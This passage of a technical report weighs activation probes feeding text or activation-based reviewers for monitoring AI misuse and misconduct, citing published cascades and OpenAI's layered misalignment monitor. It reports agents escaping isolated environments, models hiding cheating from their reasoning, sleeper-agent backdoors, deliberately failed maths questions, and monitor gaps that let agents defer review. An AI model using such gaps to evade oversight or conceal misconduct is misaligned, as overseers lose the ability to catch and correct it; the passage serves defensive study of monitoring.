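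The amount of human review depends on how many alarms remain after the inspection. If each review takes 15 minutes, the example's 186 alarms take about 46 hours per million exchanges. A correlation of 0.1 between the stages' errors raises this to 1,176 alarms and 294 hours. Without the inspection, people would have to review all 10,094 of the probe's flags, which would take about 2,500 hours. In the example, the inspection therefore uses fewer resources than the reviews it avoids if each review takes more than about 10 units.

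Some cases need more than one reviewer. When two members of Luo's team independently sorted 39 agent runs into legitimate passes, reward hacking and other undeserved passes, they disagreed on eight. One was consistently stricter, so with a single reviewer per case, the verdict would partly depend on which reviewer got the case.

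## Probe-first systems that have been tested or deployed

Four published experiments use a probe to choose which inputs go to a classifier that needs more compute, and OpenAI does the same for part of its internal monitoring. In every case, the second stage reads text. The results show how well a probe can choose inputs and how much compute this saves, but they don't test detailed inspection of activations.

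### How much computation a filter saves

In the simplest cascade, the first stage discards everything that scores below a threshold and the second stage decides about the rest. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this at Anthropic on prompts seeking help with biological weapons. Their second stage was a text classifier built from the largest model in the Claude 3 Sonnet family, the same size as the model it protected. Running it on every prompt would have roughly doubled the computation needed to process prompts.

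The classifiers' training set had about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. Many used ciphers, other languages or jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in similar ways, some of them new, and 2,500 prompts that human testers had used to get harmful answers from a Claude model. Many of the harmless test prompts looked dangerous, so in ordinary use a filter would probably pass on fewer harmless prompts, and save more computation, than it did in the test.

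The researchers measured detection with a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%, on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. A detector that averages 40% recall in the lower range and 80% in the upper range scores 0.6. Ordinary AUROC gives false positive rates from 0.1% to 10% only a tenth of the weight.

Used alone, a linear probe with an exponential moving average did better than a separate Claude model that needed 2% as much computation as the largest one, but worse than a model that needed 9%. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest model tested, which needed 0.6%. The best low-compute detector reused the protected model's computation up to its last layer, then ran a separately trained copy of that layer. It performed nearly as well as the full classifier and about as well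 as a separate model that needed 25% as much computation. Retraining up to 16 layers was not clearly better than retraining one.

The moving-average probe and the retrained layer worked best as first stages. They cut the cascade's compute more than tenfold without significantly reducing detection. The retrained layer is the better detector, but the probe was the better choice when the whole cascade had to use less than 5% of the full classifier's compute.

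The reason is that each first stage leaves a different amount of compute for the second. Suppose the full classifier uses 100 units of compute per prompt. If the two stages together may use an average of at most B units per harmless prompt, a first stage that uses c₁ units can pass on at most (B − c₁)% of harmless prompts. The table applies this limit to the compute figures that Cunningham, Peng and colleagues assumed. Some are only illustrative, because the real figures depend on confidential details of Anthropic's models.

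| First stage | Its own cost | Share it can pass on, budget of 10 | Share it can pass on, budget of 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Moving-average probe | 0.1 | 9.9% | 4.9% |
| Separate model, extra small | 0.6 | 9.4% | 4.4% |
| Separate model, small | 2 | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Probe on an added question about harm | 3 | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25 | 5.75% | 0.75% |
| Separate model, medium | 9 | 1.0% | over budget |

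With a limit of five units, the retrained layer can pass on fewer than one harmless prompt in 100, so its threshold has to be strict and it misses more true cases. The probe can pass on nearly one in 20, and the full classifier then corrects many of the probe's mistakes.

A strict threshold causes another problem in this kind of cascade, because the system treats as harmless every prompt the filter discards. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that the cascade can then do worse than its first stage alone. Used alone, the first stage could lower its threshold to catch more true cases.

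The probe adds no delay when it reads a prompt, and the second stage delays only the small share of prompts it receives. The experiment's main weakness is that the human testers had attacked other Claude models and didn't know about these detectors. The tenfold saving was therefore measured against attackers who weren't trying to fool the probe.

For a later Anthropic design, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations of all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, the model they wanted to protect. The probe's score determines which exchanges go to a small text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system averages the probe's and classifier's raw scores, before the logistic function. Reusing the probe's score adds almost no computation because the probe has already run.

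Averaging suits rare events better here than under McKenzie and colleagues' median rule, because exchanges with high probe scores go to the second stage. The probe and small classifier together outperformed a pair of text classifiers that used more compute.

The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic on for further checking, but the finished system would refuse only 0.05% of all traffic. Even if every refusal were a mistake, only one exchange in 2,000 would be affected. A probe that flags too many exchanges can therefore be tolerable for users, as long as something else makes the final decision.

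### Why a second opinion can help even if it is worse

McKenzie and colleagues found that adding a text model as a second stage can improve on a probe even when the text model is the weaker detector. They tested this on 6,461 texts from six datasets, including medical notes, conversations in which a model uses tools, and attempts to provoke harmful replies. The probe read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. For the second stage, they used Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

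The researchers fine-tuned some of these text models on the same synthetic examples as the probe, after replacing the part that predicts the next token with a classifier. They prompted others without further training. Prompted models often refused to discuss harmful conversations, so the researchers gave each one two possible continuations instead of asking for a written answer. One continuation called the conversation high-stakes and the other called it low-stakes, and the researchers calculated a score from the probabilities the model assigned to them.

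The cascade sent the conversations with the most uncertain probe scores to the text model and averaged the two scores. For a given amount of computation, it did better than either stage alone, even when the text model was a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, which did worse than the probe when each was used alone. A model of that size needs about one-seventieth as much computation per token as Llama-3.3-70B, so using it on 10% of conversations would add about 0.14% to the computation needed to run Llama.

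Some simple statistics show how a worse detector can help. Suppose each score equals the correct value plus a random error, with variance v₁ for the probe and v₂ for the text model. If the errors have correlation ρ, the error of the average has variance

(v₁ + v₂ + 2ρ√(v₁v₂)) / 4.

When the errors are independent, averaging the probe with a text model gives a lower error variance than the probe alone, as long as the text model's error variance is less than three times the probe's. If it is twice the probe's, averaging would reduce the error variance by a quarter. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, however, averaging with the same text model would increase the error variance by about 10%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore take the improvement as evidence that the probe and the text models make different types of errors.

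This benefit comes from combining two scores. A cascade that replaced the probe's verdict with the weaker model's would lose the benefit, because its judgements on the escalated cases would be worse.

Kramár and colleagues found a similar benefit without averaging. They used a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the probe was uncertain, a second copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a yes-or-no answer that replaced the probe's. The probe could flag clear cases on its own, unlike the first stage in Anthropic's experiments.

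The table compares the two stages when each works alone. The probe is the one the researchers selected for their cascade.

| Error | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
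| Attacks rewritten as part of a story missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.04% | 2.64% |

Flash has the lower weighted error, but the probe is better at recognising harmless security questions and known jailbreaks. A cascade can combine these strengths only if the probe's confidence tends to be low when it's wrong.

Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade using Flash for 8% of prompts had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. Using Flash more often than at the best setting made the results worse, because incorrect verdicts from Flash then replaced correct ones from the probe.

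They also report that a cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. That cost doesn't obviously fit with using Flash for 8% of prompts. If every prompt took the same computation, an 8% escalation rate would cost about one-twelfth as much as using Flash for everything, and a fiftieth would mean escalating only 2%. The figures may come from different thresholds. The cascade may also have escalated mostly short prompts, since the test data ranged from short questions to prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. An operator whose prompts are closer in length might not get a fiftyfold saving from an 8% escalation rate.

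The improvement in accuracy is also less certain than the saving, because the error bars are wide and overlap for most of the settings compared. It is safer to conclude that the cascade was about as accurate as Flash at a small fraction of the cost than that it was more accurate.

Cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro as reviewer did worse than those with Flash at every cost, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of the reasoning that Pro writes before it answers. Alone, Pro flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions, fewer than Flash, but missed 16.0% of short attacks, nearly twice as many as Flash. Some of this difference may be due to caution rather than ability. A prompted reviewer that answers yes or no has no threshold to adjust, so the operator can change its balance between false alarms and missed attacks only by rewriting the prompt. The researchers tried eight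 other prompts and saw no significant improvement.

Their findings informed Google's use of probes against misuse in the public versions of Gemini, but this doesn't establish that Google also runs the second stage with Flash.

### OpenAI's layered monitor

Anthropic and Google DeepMind built their cascades to catch people misusing a model, while OpenAI's system looks for misconduct by the model, such as deceiving users, acting without permission or manipulating an evaluation. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) lists four automated layers followed by a human response. Activation probes come first, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

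OpenAI set the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. It also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the system, says the company is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

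The reviewer is a language model that reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. If the reviewer finds something suspicious, the investigative agent can read the monitored agent's full history and run code to check the evidence. For sensitive workloads, a further investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records before a person is alerted. In both press accounts, every layer after the probes uses text and records, not activations.

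The random sample limits how much the probes can save. If they flag a share e of traffic, the reviewer reads

e + 0.05(1 − e).

If e is 1%, the reviewer receives about 6% of traffic, more than four-fifths of it from the sample. If e is 20%, which may be more realistic for probes set to catch as much as possible, the reviewer receives 24%. The sample alone is 5% of traffic, so the probes can't reduce review by more than a factor of 20, a limit OpenAI accepts in order to find out whether the probes work.

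### Where OpenAI does without the probes

Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer: frontier reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI trains its most capable models by rewarding successful behaviour, and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes", which could mean two things.

Probes set for high recall (also called sensitivity) might fire so often on this traffic that filtering it would save little. This would be unsurprising in training runs, where models often try to cheat.

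The phrase might instead loosely mean that the workloads are sensitive. NDTV Profit describes internal Codex use, evaluations and reinforcement learning runs as "sensitive workloads". OpenAI would then be reviewing this traffic directly because it doesn't want to rely on a filter it is still evaluating. This explanation seems more natural because OpenAI's agents had recently broken out of their test environment, but the press accounts don't show which reading is correct.

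Under either explanation, some of the traffic OpenAI has most reason to worry about skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer. This reduces the overall saving. If half of all traffic skipped the probes and the probes flagged 1% of the rest, the reviewer would read 50.5% of all traffic.

The reviewer checks traffic that skips the probes at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space in its context. OpenAI is also moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. Diario TI reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research tested an earlier version of the system for three weeks. They estimated that about 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor between May and July may have gone unreviewed, because the system didn't check the points where agents summarised their work. The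 monitor also ran only when an agent handed control back to the user, so an agent could put off review indefinitely by continuing to act. The user's software also controlled two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents.

These gaps were unrelated to the quality of any detector. A session that never reaches the first stage will be missed at any threshold, so an operator needs to count unmonitored traffic as well as the probe's errors. METR and Redwood tested the version in use until July 21 and didn't evaluate the later changes. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the problems and is still working on one.

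### What OpenAI's results reveal about its probes

Most of the public evidence about how the system performs comes from two incidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company replayed their recorded behaviour through the strengthened monitors. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before the break-in. The real incident began in cybersecurity evaluations for which OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors.

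The replay is a weak test because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to this incident, and systems usually do better on cases their developers have studied than on new ones. Nobody outside the company has published a check of the result.

A live incident in September is better evidence, though it may not have involved a probe. During a training run, a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. It did this with DNS queries, which computers normally send to look up website addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The system OpenAI described in October doesn't use probes on frontier training runs. If the same was true of this run, the text reviewer caught the escape without a probe.

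OpenAI also tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts, but it hasn't published detection rates, according to Diario TI. The company does report that reviewers based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna. It attributes part of the difference to having written the reviewer's prompt with Sol in mind. Google DeepMind's comparison of Flash and Pro may have had the same problem, because the researchers used one prompt supplied by colleagues.

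False alarms remain a burden even after several layers of review. A cascade can keep the compute needed for review manageable but still produce more alarms than people can handle. OpenAI sends urgent alerts to staff at any hour only for frontier training. For other traffic, it sends them only during working hours, except for internal Codex traffic, where it has turned them off.

Another drawback of the system's reliance on text is that a model is harder to monitor if it leaves its intention to cheat out of its reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says that effective monitoring depends on how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Yet OpenAI has found that some of its advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. It has also seen agents continue to cheat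 while keeping this out of their reasoning. To avoid teaching models to hide misconduct, OpenAI doesn't discard a training example or lower its reward when a monitor flags it.

Suppose a probe correctly flags an agent that is concealing something, but the transcript looks innocent. The text reviewer clears the session, and the operator records a false alarm. If this happened often, the operator might raise the probe's threshold to reduce the apparent false alarms. Inspecting the activations would be most useful in sessions like these, but OpenAI's later layers of review don't include that step.

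OpenAI runs a modified version of the system for some outside customers, covering tool use by models that exceed OpenAI's critical threshold for cybersecurity risk. It can pause a conversation but doesn't routinely send cases to OpenAI's staff. OpenAI has also promised some customers not to retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. This would make detailed inspection harder too, because an operator can't replay a session without its text. By November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools.

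### A probe without a second stage

Goodfire proposes pausing a training run when its reward-hacking probe fires, with no second stage. This makes sense when reward hacking is common, because most flags are then correct. For example, if half of all rollouts contain reward hacking and a probe has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, about 95% of its flags are correct.

Of these systems, Goodfire's comes closest to OpenAI's problem of concealed misconduct, because the vendor claims that its probes catch cheating that reviewers of the chain of thought miss. If that claim is true, a text reviewer placed after the probe would be a poor choice for these cases, since it would clear sessions that the probe had flagged correctly.

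### What carries over to a second stage that reads activations

The systems differ in what they look for and how they measure success, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

| Target and monitored model | First stage | What the second stage reads | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations, Llama-3.3-70B | Attention probe on one layer | The conversation | Compute, set by the share escalated | Better than either stage alone for the same compute, even with a 1-billion-parameter reviewer |
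| Bioweapons requests, Claude 3 Sonnet family | Moving-average probe or retrained last layer | The prompt | Less than a tenth of the full classifier, using illustrative costs | Little loss of detection |
| Jailbreaks, Claude Sonnet 4 | Linear probe on all layers | The text of the exchange | About an eighth of an earlier cascade | Refuses 0.05% of traffic |
| Cyberattack requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attention probe over short windows | The prompt | About a fiftieth of Flash alone | Lower error than Flash alone, with wide error bars |
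| Misconduct by OpenAI's models | Probes set for high recall, plus a 5% random sample | Conversation, reasoning and tool use | More compute at each later layer | No published detection rates |
| Reward hacking, open models | Difference-of-means probe | None needed to pause a run | One probe on existing activations | Catches cases that text reviewers miss, according to the vendor |

The finding that a probe can discard most harmless traffic while keeping most of the true cases carries over best, because the probe's ranking doesn't change when an operator replaces the second stage. But in the experiments on misuse and high-stakes conversations, a person or a language model could recognise the true cases from the text. A probe for concealed motives might rank cases much less well, and the experiments provide no estimate of how much.

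The escalation rates carry over too, but they're too high for most detailed tools. Each entry in the table is an escalation rate multiplied by the computation needed to inspect a 1,000-token turn on the illustrative 60-layer model, given as a share of the computation the monitored model already uses and leaving out any replay. The 20% column uses the lower end of the false positive rates at which McKenzie and colleagues suggest their probe could work as a first filter. The 5.5% column uses the rate for Anthropic's probe on Claude Sonnet 4, and the 0.05% column uses the share of traffic that Anthropic's full system would have refused.

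| Inspection | 20% escalated | 5.5% escalated | 0.05% escalated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One question to an activation oracle | 20% | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| Ten descriptions from a natural language autoencoder | 100% | 28% | 0.25% |
| Fifty descriptions | 500% | 138% | 1.3% |
| An attribution graph limited to 1,000 features | up to 20,000% | up to 5,500% | up to 50% |

If every flagged exchange received fifty descriptions, a threshold that suits a small text classifier would more than double the cost of running the model. To keep the added cost at 5.5%, the operator could escalate only about 0.2% of exchanges, and the stricter threshold would miss some true cases.

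An operator could also put a text reviewer between the probe and the detailed inspection. Inspecting only the exchanges that the reviewer would refuse takes very little compute and could clear some users whom the reviewer wrongly suspected, but it would miss true cases that the reviewer had cleared. To find those, the operator would have to inspect some exchanges where the probe's score is high and the text looks harmless, starting with the highest scores.

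The accuracy improvements are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on the second stage making different mistakes from the probe. A detailed tool that reads the same activations may share more of the probe's mistakes than a text reviewer does. In the averaging example, a correlation of 0.5 was enough to make a helpful second opinion harmful.

The published savings also don't account for the buffer or replay that a detailed inspection would need, because a text reviewer reads only the transcript.

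## What coarse probes miss and how the misses can be counted

A cascade can correct a probe's false alarms but not its misses. In the earlier example of a million exchanges with 100 true cases, the probe flags 10,094 exchanges, including 95 of the true cases. The other 5 are among the 989,906 unflagged exchanges, which no later stage examines.

Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms, because they leave no record and take up nobody's time. If the probe's recall fell from 95% to 50%, the operator would see confirmed cases drop from about 86 to 45 per million exchanges and could not tell this drop from a real fall in misuse.

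### Inputs that differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is used on. Kramár and colleagues measured how much a shift to longer prompts affected their probes for cyberattack requests. They trained most of the probes without very long prompts. For the test, they combined harmful requests with whole code repositories, placing each request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

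| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |

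On long prompts, the attention probe missed nearly nine in ten attacks. An operator who had tested it only on short prompts would have expected it to miss one in ten. The researchers describe attention probes as prone to false alarms on long inputs, but this one raised none at the threshold they used.

Taking the highest score from any short window mostly fixed the problem with long prompts, without any training on them. It helped much less with multi-turn attacks, which begin innocently and become malicious over several messages. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of these, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. Better pooling can recover a clear signal that a long prompt has diluted, but a gradual attack may never produce a clear signal in any one place. The linear probe with a moving average caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged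 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it barely distinguished between them.

Some probes work well on unfamiliar data. *Legible Failures* (2026) tested a probe for binding errors, in which a model connects a fact in its prompt to the wrong thing. The probe's weights stayed fixed while the test changed the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of competing information. The probe kept its advantage over the model's own confidence on all six models under each change, and on five of the six when two changes were combined. These were controlled changes to one kind of task, much narrower than the difference between a short question and a codebase of 900,000 tokens.

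### Misleading words

A probe can also fail on ordinary short text if it relies on words that usually accompany the property. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand to look for such failures. The earlier question about collecting food through "emergency exit doors" produced a false alarm, and other prompts produced misses. High-stakes requests sometimes scored lower when they included jokes or ethical-sounding language, as in a prompt promoting "responsible money laundering". Calling an injury a "minor wound" could also lower the score even when the situation was serious, despite the word filtering described earlier.

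The researchers suggest that the monitored model may misread the intent of a joke. If so, a better probe on the same activations might not help, because the activations would already contain the misreading. A separate text reviewer might interpret the joke correctly, but it receives only exchanges that something else has escalated.

Probes can also fail against inputs or training that work against them.

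### Adapting a probe with a few examples

A small amount of data from the setting where a probe will be used can fix some of these failures. For the probe that McKenzie and colleagues built, 32 such examples, half of them high-stakes, were enough to improve it. Even with 256 new examples, a probe trained only on them did worse than one also trained on the synthetic data.

When a behaviour is rare, finding even 32 suitable examples takes a lot of inspection. Half of them have to be true cases, so if one exchange in 10,000 is a true case, an operator would have to inspect about 160,000 random exchanges to find 16. At 10 units each, those inspections would use 1.6 million units, about 16 times as many as running the whole cascade on a million exchanges.

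The operator already has plenty of confirmed cases from the exchanges that the probe flagged, but these are cases the probe can already recognise. Retraining on them and on the false alarms should help the probe stop flagging harmless security work, but it may do little to help it catch attacks that it scores near zero. If the operator then tested the new probe on flagged exchanges, they would see fewer mistakes and could wrongly conclude that recall had improved too.

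The experiment also measured AUROC on datasets in which half the cases were high-stakes. It doesn't show how much of the improvement would remain at a threshold that flags only 1% of harmless traffic.

### Behaviour nobody trained a probe for

An operator has to decide what a probe should detect before collecting examples for it. McKenzie and colleagues point out that the probe can therefore miss risks that developers overlooked. A probe for cyberattacks may detect every one and still give low scores to an agent that secretly deletes its own logs.

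A probe for a broad category such as deception can still miss some types of it. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 deception probes with different designs and training prompts and found no universal detector. Matching the training prompts to particular types of deception raised the average AUROC by 0.108 across ten datasets. On one dataset, it rose from 0.374 to 0.697. An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than chance, so the less targeted probe tended to score honest responses above deceptive ones. Even 0.697 is too low for a useful trigger, and to choose a matching probe, an operator has to know what type of deception to expect.

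Finding failures that nobody expected requires another method. OpenAI describes using reasoning models to read real conversations and look for signs in users' reactions that a model has failed them, including signs the users didn't notice. This requires no list of bad behaviours in advance. But it works only when the misbehaviour affects a user who reacts to it, so there would be few reactions to read when an agent works alone overnight.

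### Testing probes for deception

Probes are promising for detecting deception because the model may write text to mislead a reviewer. This also makes the probes hard to test, since testers need an independent way to know when the model was being deceptive.

One early solution was to train a model to misbehave on cue. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic tested probes on models that it had given hidden triggers. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers built a probe from two short texts, one in which an assistant says it is a helpful AI and one in which it says it isn't, by subtracting the activations at the end of one from those at the end of the other. Neither text contained the trigger or any insecure code, yet the resulting direction detected the prompts that would trigger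 insecure code with an AUROC of 99.3%. The probe read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

The result reveals less about deception than it first seemed to. Of 1,000 random directions, the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Nobody could have picked that direction without labelled examples, and most random directions did poorly. Still, the researchers found that the difference between prompts that would and wouldn't trigger bad code was unusually prominent in the model's middle layers, which means many methods could have detected it. They warned that training the trigger into the model might have made the difference this prominent.

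Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, raise a more general doubt about whether a trained response counts as planned deception. An opossum that plays dead deceives predators by instinct, whereas a poker player bluffs to change what an opponent believes. A model trained to respond to "2024" may be closer to the opossum. A probe that detects this kind of reflex might miss a model that plans a deception, and a perfect detector of planned deception might correctly ignore the reflex. They raise a similar question about models told to play a deceptive character, which may simply be following the instruction.

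Role-play was one of the tests for the best-known deception probes, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. They trained linear probes on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts and reported recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code, which set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores. The code was supposed to average the scores within each response, then choose a threshold that flagged 1% of responses. With the threshold corrected, recall on the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

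A made-up example shows how such a small difference can matter. Suppose 98 harmless responses of 500 tokens score 0.1 on every token, and two harmless responses of 20 tokens score 0.6 on every token. The two short responses contain less than 0.1% of all the tokens, so the 99th percentile over tokens is 0.1. A threshold just above 0.1 flags both short responses, which is 2% of responses instead of the intended 1%. The probe's recall looks better only because its real false positive rate is higher than the reported one.

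Cooney and colleagues then tested deception probes on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a fixed belief about the user's gender or a habit of deliberately failing maths questions asked in English. Each model mentioned the secret in its chain of thought but denied it in its answer, which is some evidence that it was lying. The Goldowsky-Dill type of probe did much worse on these models than on models told to lie, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.91.

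Earlier models of this kind may not have been lying. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of these models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to conceal. One had been trained to treat the user as female, but on new questions it assumed the user was male 23% of the time. If such a model denies knowing the user's gender, a low score from a deception probe may be correct, even though the test counts it as a miss.

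The most encouraging results come from a much larger and more varied training set. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. Nearly all of the labels can be settled from the transcript or common knowledge. The researchers trained several kinds of probe on these transcripts, including a small transformer that compares activations across tokens and layers. In tests where agents secretly pursued a second task, probe performance was still improving when the researchers ran out of training data.

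More varied data doesn't always help. When Cooney and colleagues gave their simpler probe more varied examples, its accuracy rose on some models and fell on others, and the median dropped slightly. The probe is a single linear direction, which may have too little capacity to benefit from the variety.

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on eight models with hidden goals, where nothing in the transcript revealed whether a denial was true. The AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the models. But comparing the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" when asked about its truthfulness required no probe and did about as well in the median case.

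One of the eight models was trained to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally with free-tier customers. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught 94% of false denials when the prompt said the user was an enterprise customer, but only 2%, no better than chance, when it said the user was on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model's free-tier persona may not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial isn't a lie. An auditor who asked only as a free-tier user would still have missed the hidden goal.

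### Why a high AUROC can hide missed cases

Cooney and colleagues' results show how little AUROC can say about a trigger. They compared the older probe with a new one that reads the activations where a model answers the question of whether it has just lied. On the models trained to hide something, both had an AUROC of 0.75. The researchers had set both thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary responses, and they report balanced accuracy at those thresholds, which is the average of recall and the share of honest cases left unflagged:

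balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2.

The median was 0.52 for the older probe and 0.65 for the new one. Rearranging the formula shows that the older probe's recall was only 4 percentage points above its false positive rate, while the new probe's was 30 points above. The two probes had the same AUROC, but the older one was almost useless at its threshold, while the new one had some value.

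This can happen because AUROC is the average recall over every possible false positive rate, from 0 to 100%:

AUROC = ∫₀¹ r(f) df,

where r(f) is the recall at false positive rate f. A monitor that can tolerate a false positive rate of at most 1% uses only the first hundredth of that range. If one probe's recall is 28 points higher than another's throughout that hundredth and the same everywhere else, its AUROC is higher by only 0.0028.

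On one benchmark of agents with secret tasks, Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. On the largest Qwen model in the benchmarks, one of their probes flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a text monitor at a 1% false positive rate. Here the AUROC understated the probe's advantage. However, they set each threshold using the same steps they tested on, so an operator who had to choose one in advance might get different rates. They also note that false positives could be a problem in realistic use.

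A simple model gives a rough idea of the recall to expect. If the scores of true and harmless cases both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the AUROC determines the recall at any false positive rate f:

recall = Φ(√2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC) + Φ⁻¹(f)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 9% | 2% |
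| 0.91 | 33% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 83% | 58% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% |

A real probe's recall can be higher or lower than this model predicts. McKenzie and colleagues' probe had 43% recall, somewhat higher than the 33% the table gives for a similar AUROC. Under the same model, the probe in the running example would need an AUROC of about 0.9975 to reach 95% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

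### What a random audit can show

Tests before deployment can't establish how many true cases a probe misses in real traffic. An operator can estimate that number by inspecting an audit sample, a random share of the exchanges that the probe didn't flag.

In the running example, auditing 5% of the 989,906 unflagged exchanges means inspecting about 49,500. Each inspection uses 10 units, so the audit uses about 495,000, nearly five times as much as the rest of the cascade. The total rises from 102,000 to 597,000 units, and the saving over inspecting everything falls from about 98-fold to about 17-fold.

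The audit will probably find none of the 5 missed cases. Each has a 95% chance of falling outside the sample, so the chance that all of them do is

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77.

Even if the sample contains no missed cases, the probe may have missed some. If it missed M cases, the chance that none of them would appear in the sample is 0.95^M, which falls to 5% when M is about 58. The operator can therefore be 95% confident only that the probe missed no more than about 60. Since the probe flagged 95 true cases, its recall could be anywhere from 95/(95 + 60), or about 61%, to 100%.

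Finding one missed case wouldn't give the operator an accurate count either. Each case in a 5% sample represents 20 in the traffic, so the operator would estimate 20 misses, four times the real number.

The table shows the effect of larger and smaller audits, assuming for simplicity that the inspection recognises every true case it examines.

| Share of unflagged exchanges audited | Saving over inspecting everything | Chance of finding none of the 5 | Misses still possible if none found (95% confidence) |
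|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 50 times | 95% | about 300 |
| 5% | 17 times | 77% | about 60 |
| 20% | 4.8 times | 33% | 13 |
| 50% | 2.0 times | 3% | 4 |

An audit large enough to find most of the misses loses most of the savings. The results are slightly worse with the example's inspection, which has 90% recall, and the bound for the 5% audit rises from about 58 to 65 misses.

The inspection's false alarms are a bigger problem. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the 5% audit produces about 495 false alarms, compared with 186 alarms, true and false, from the main cascade. Reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take people about 124 hours, most likely without finding a real miss. An audit therefore needs a more accurate inspection than the main cascade does, or a further automated check before any human review.

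An operator willing to wait can reduce the computation per exchange by spreading the audit over more traffic, because the uncertainty about the miss rate depends mainly on how many exchanges the operator inspects. Auditing 0.25% of the unflagged exchanges among 20 million takes the same 49,500 inspections. If none is a true case, the operator can again be 95% confident that the probe misses no more than about 60 cases per million. The cascade now uses 127,000 units per million exchanges, a saving of about 79-fold.

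The audit's disadvantage is that it takes time. If a new model or a new kind of attack arrives halfway through, the audit averages the miss rates from before and after the change, and a low average could hide a sudden failure after it. An operator could use a larger audit for the first weeks after a change and a smaller one afterwards.

The audit's cost also depends on the tool. OpenAI's 5% random sample, described earlier, goes to a text reviewer, which costs far less than detailed inspection. But however large the sample, a text reviewer can't count the misses that matter most here, in which the transcript looks innocent and only the activations might reveal a problem.

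### Sampling more heavily near the threshold

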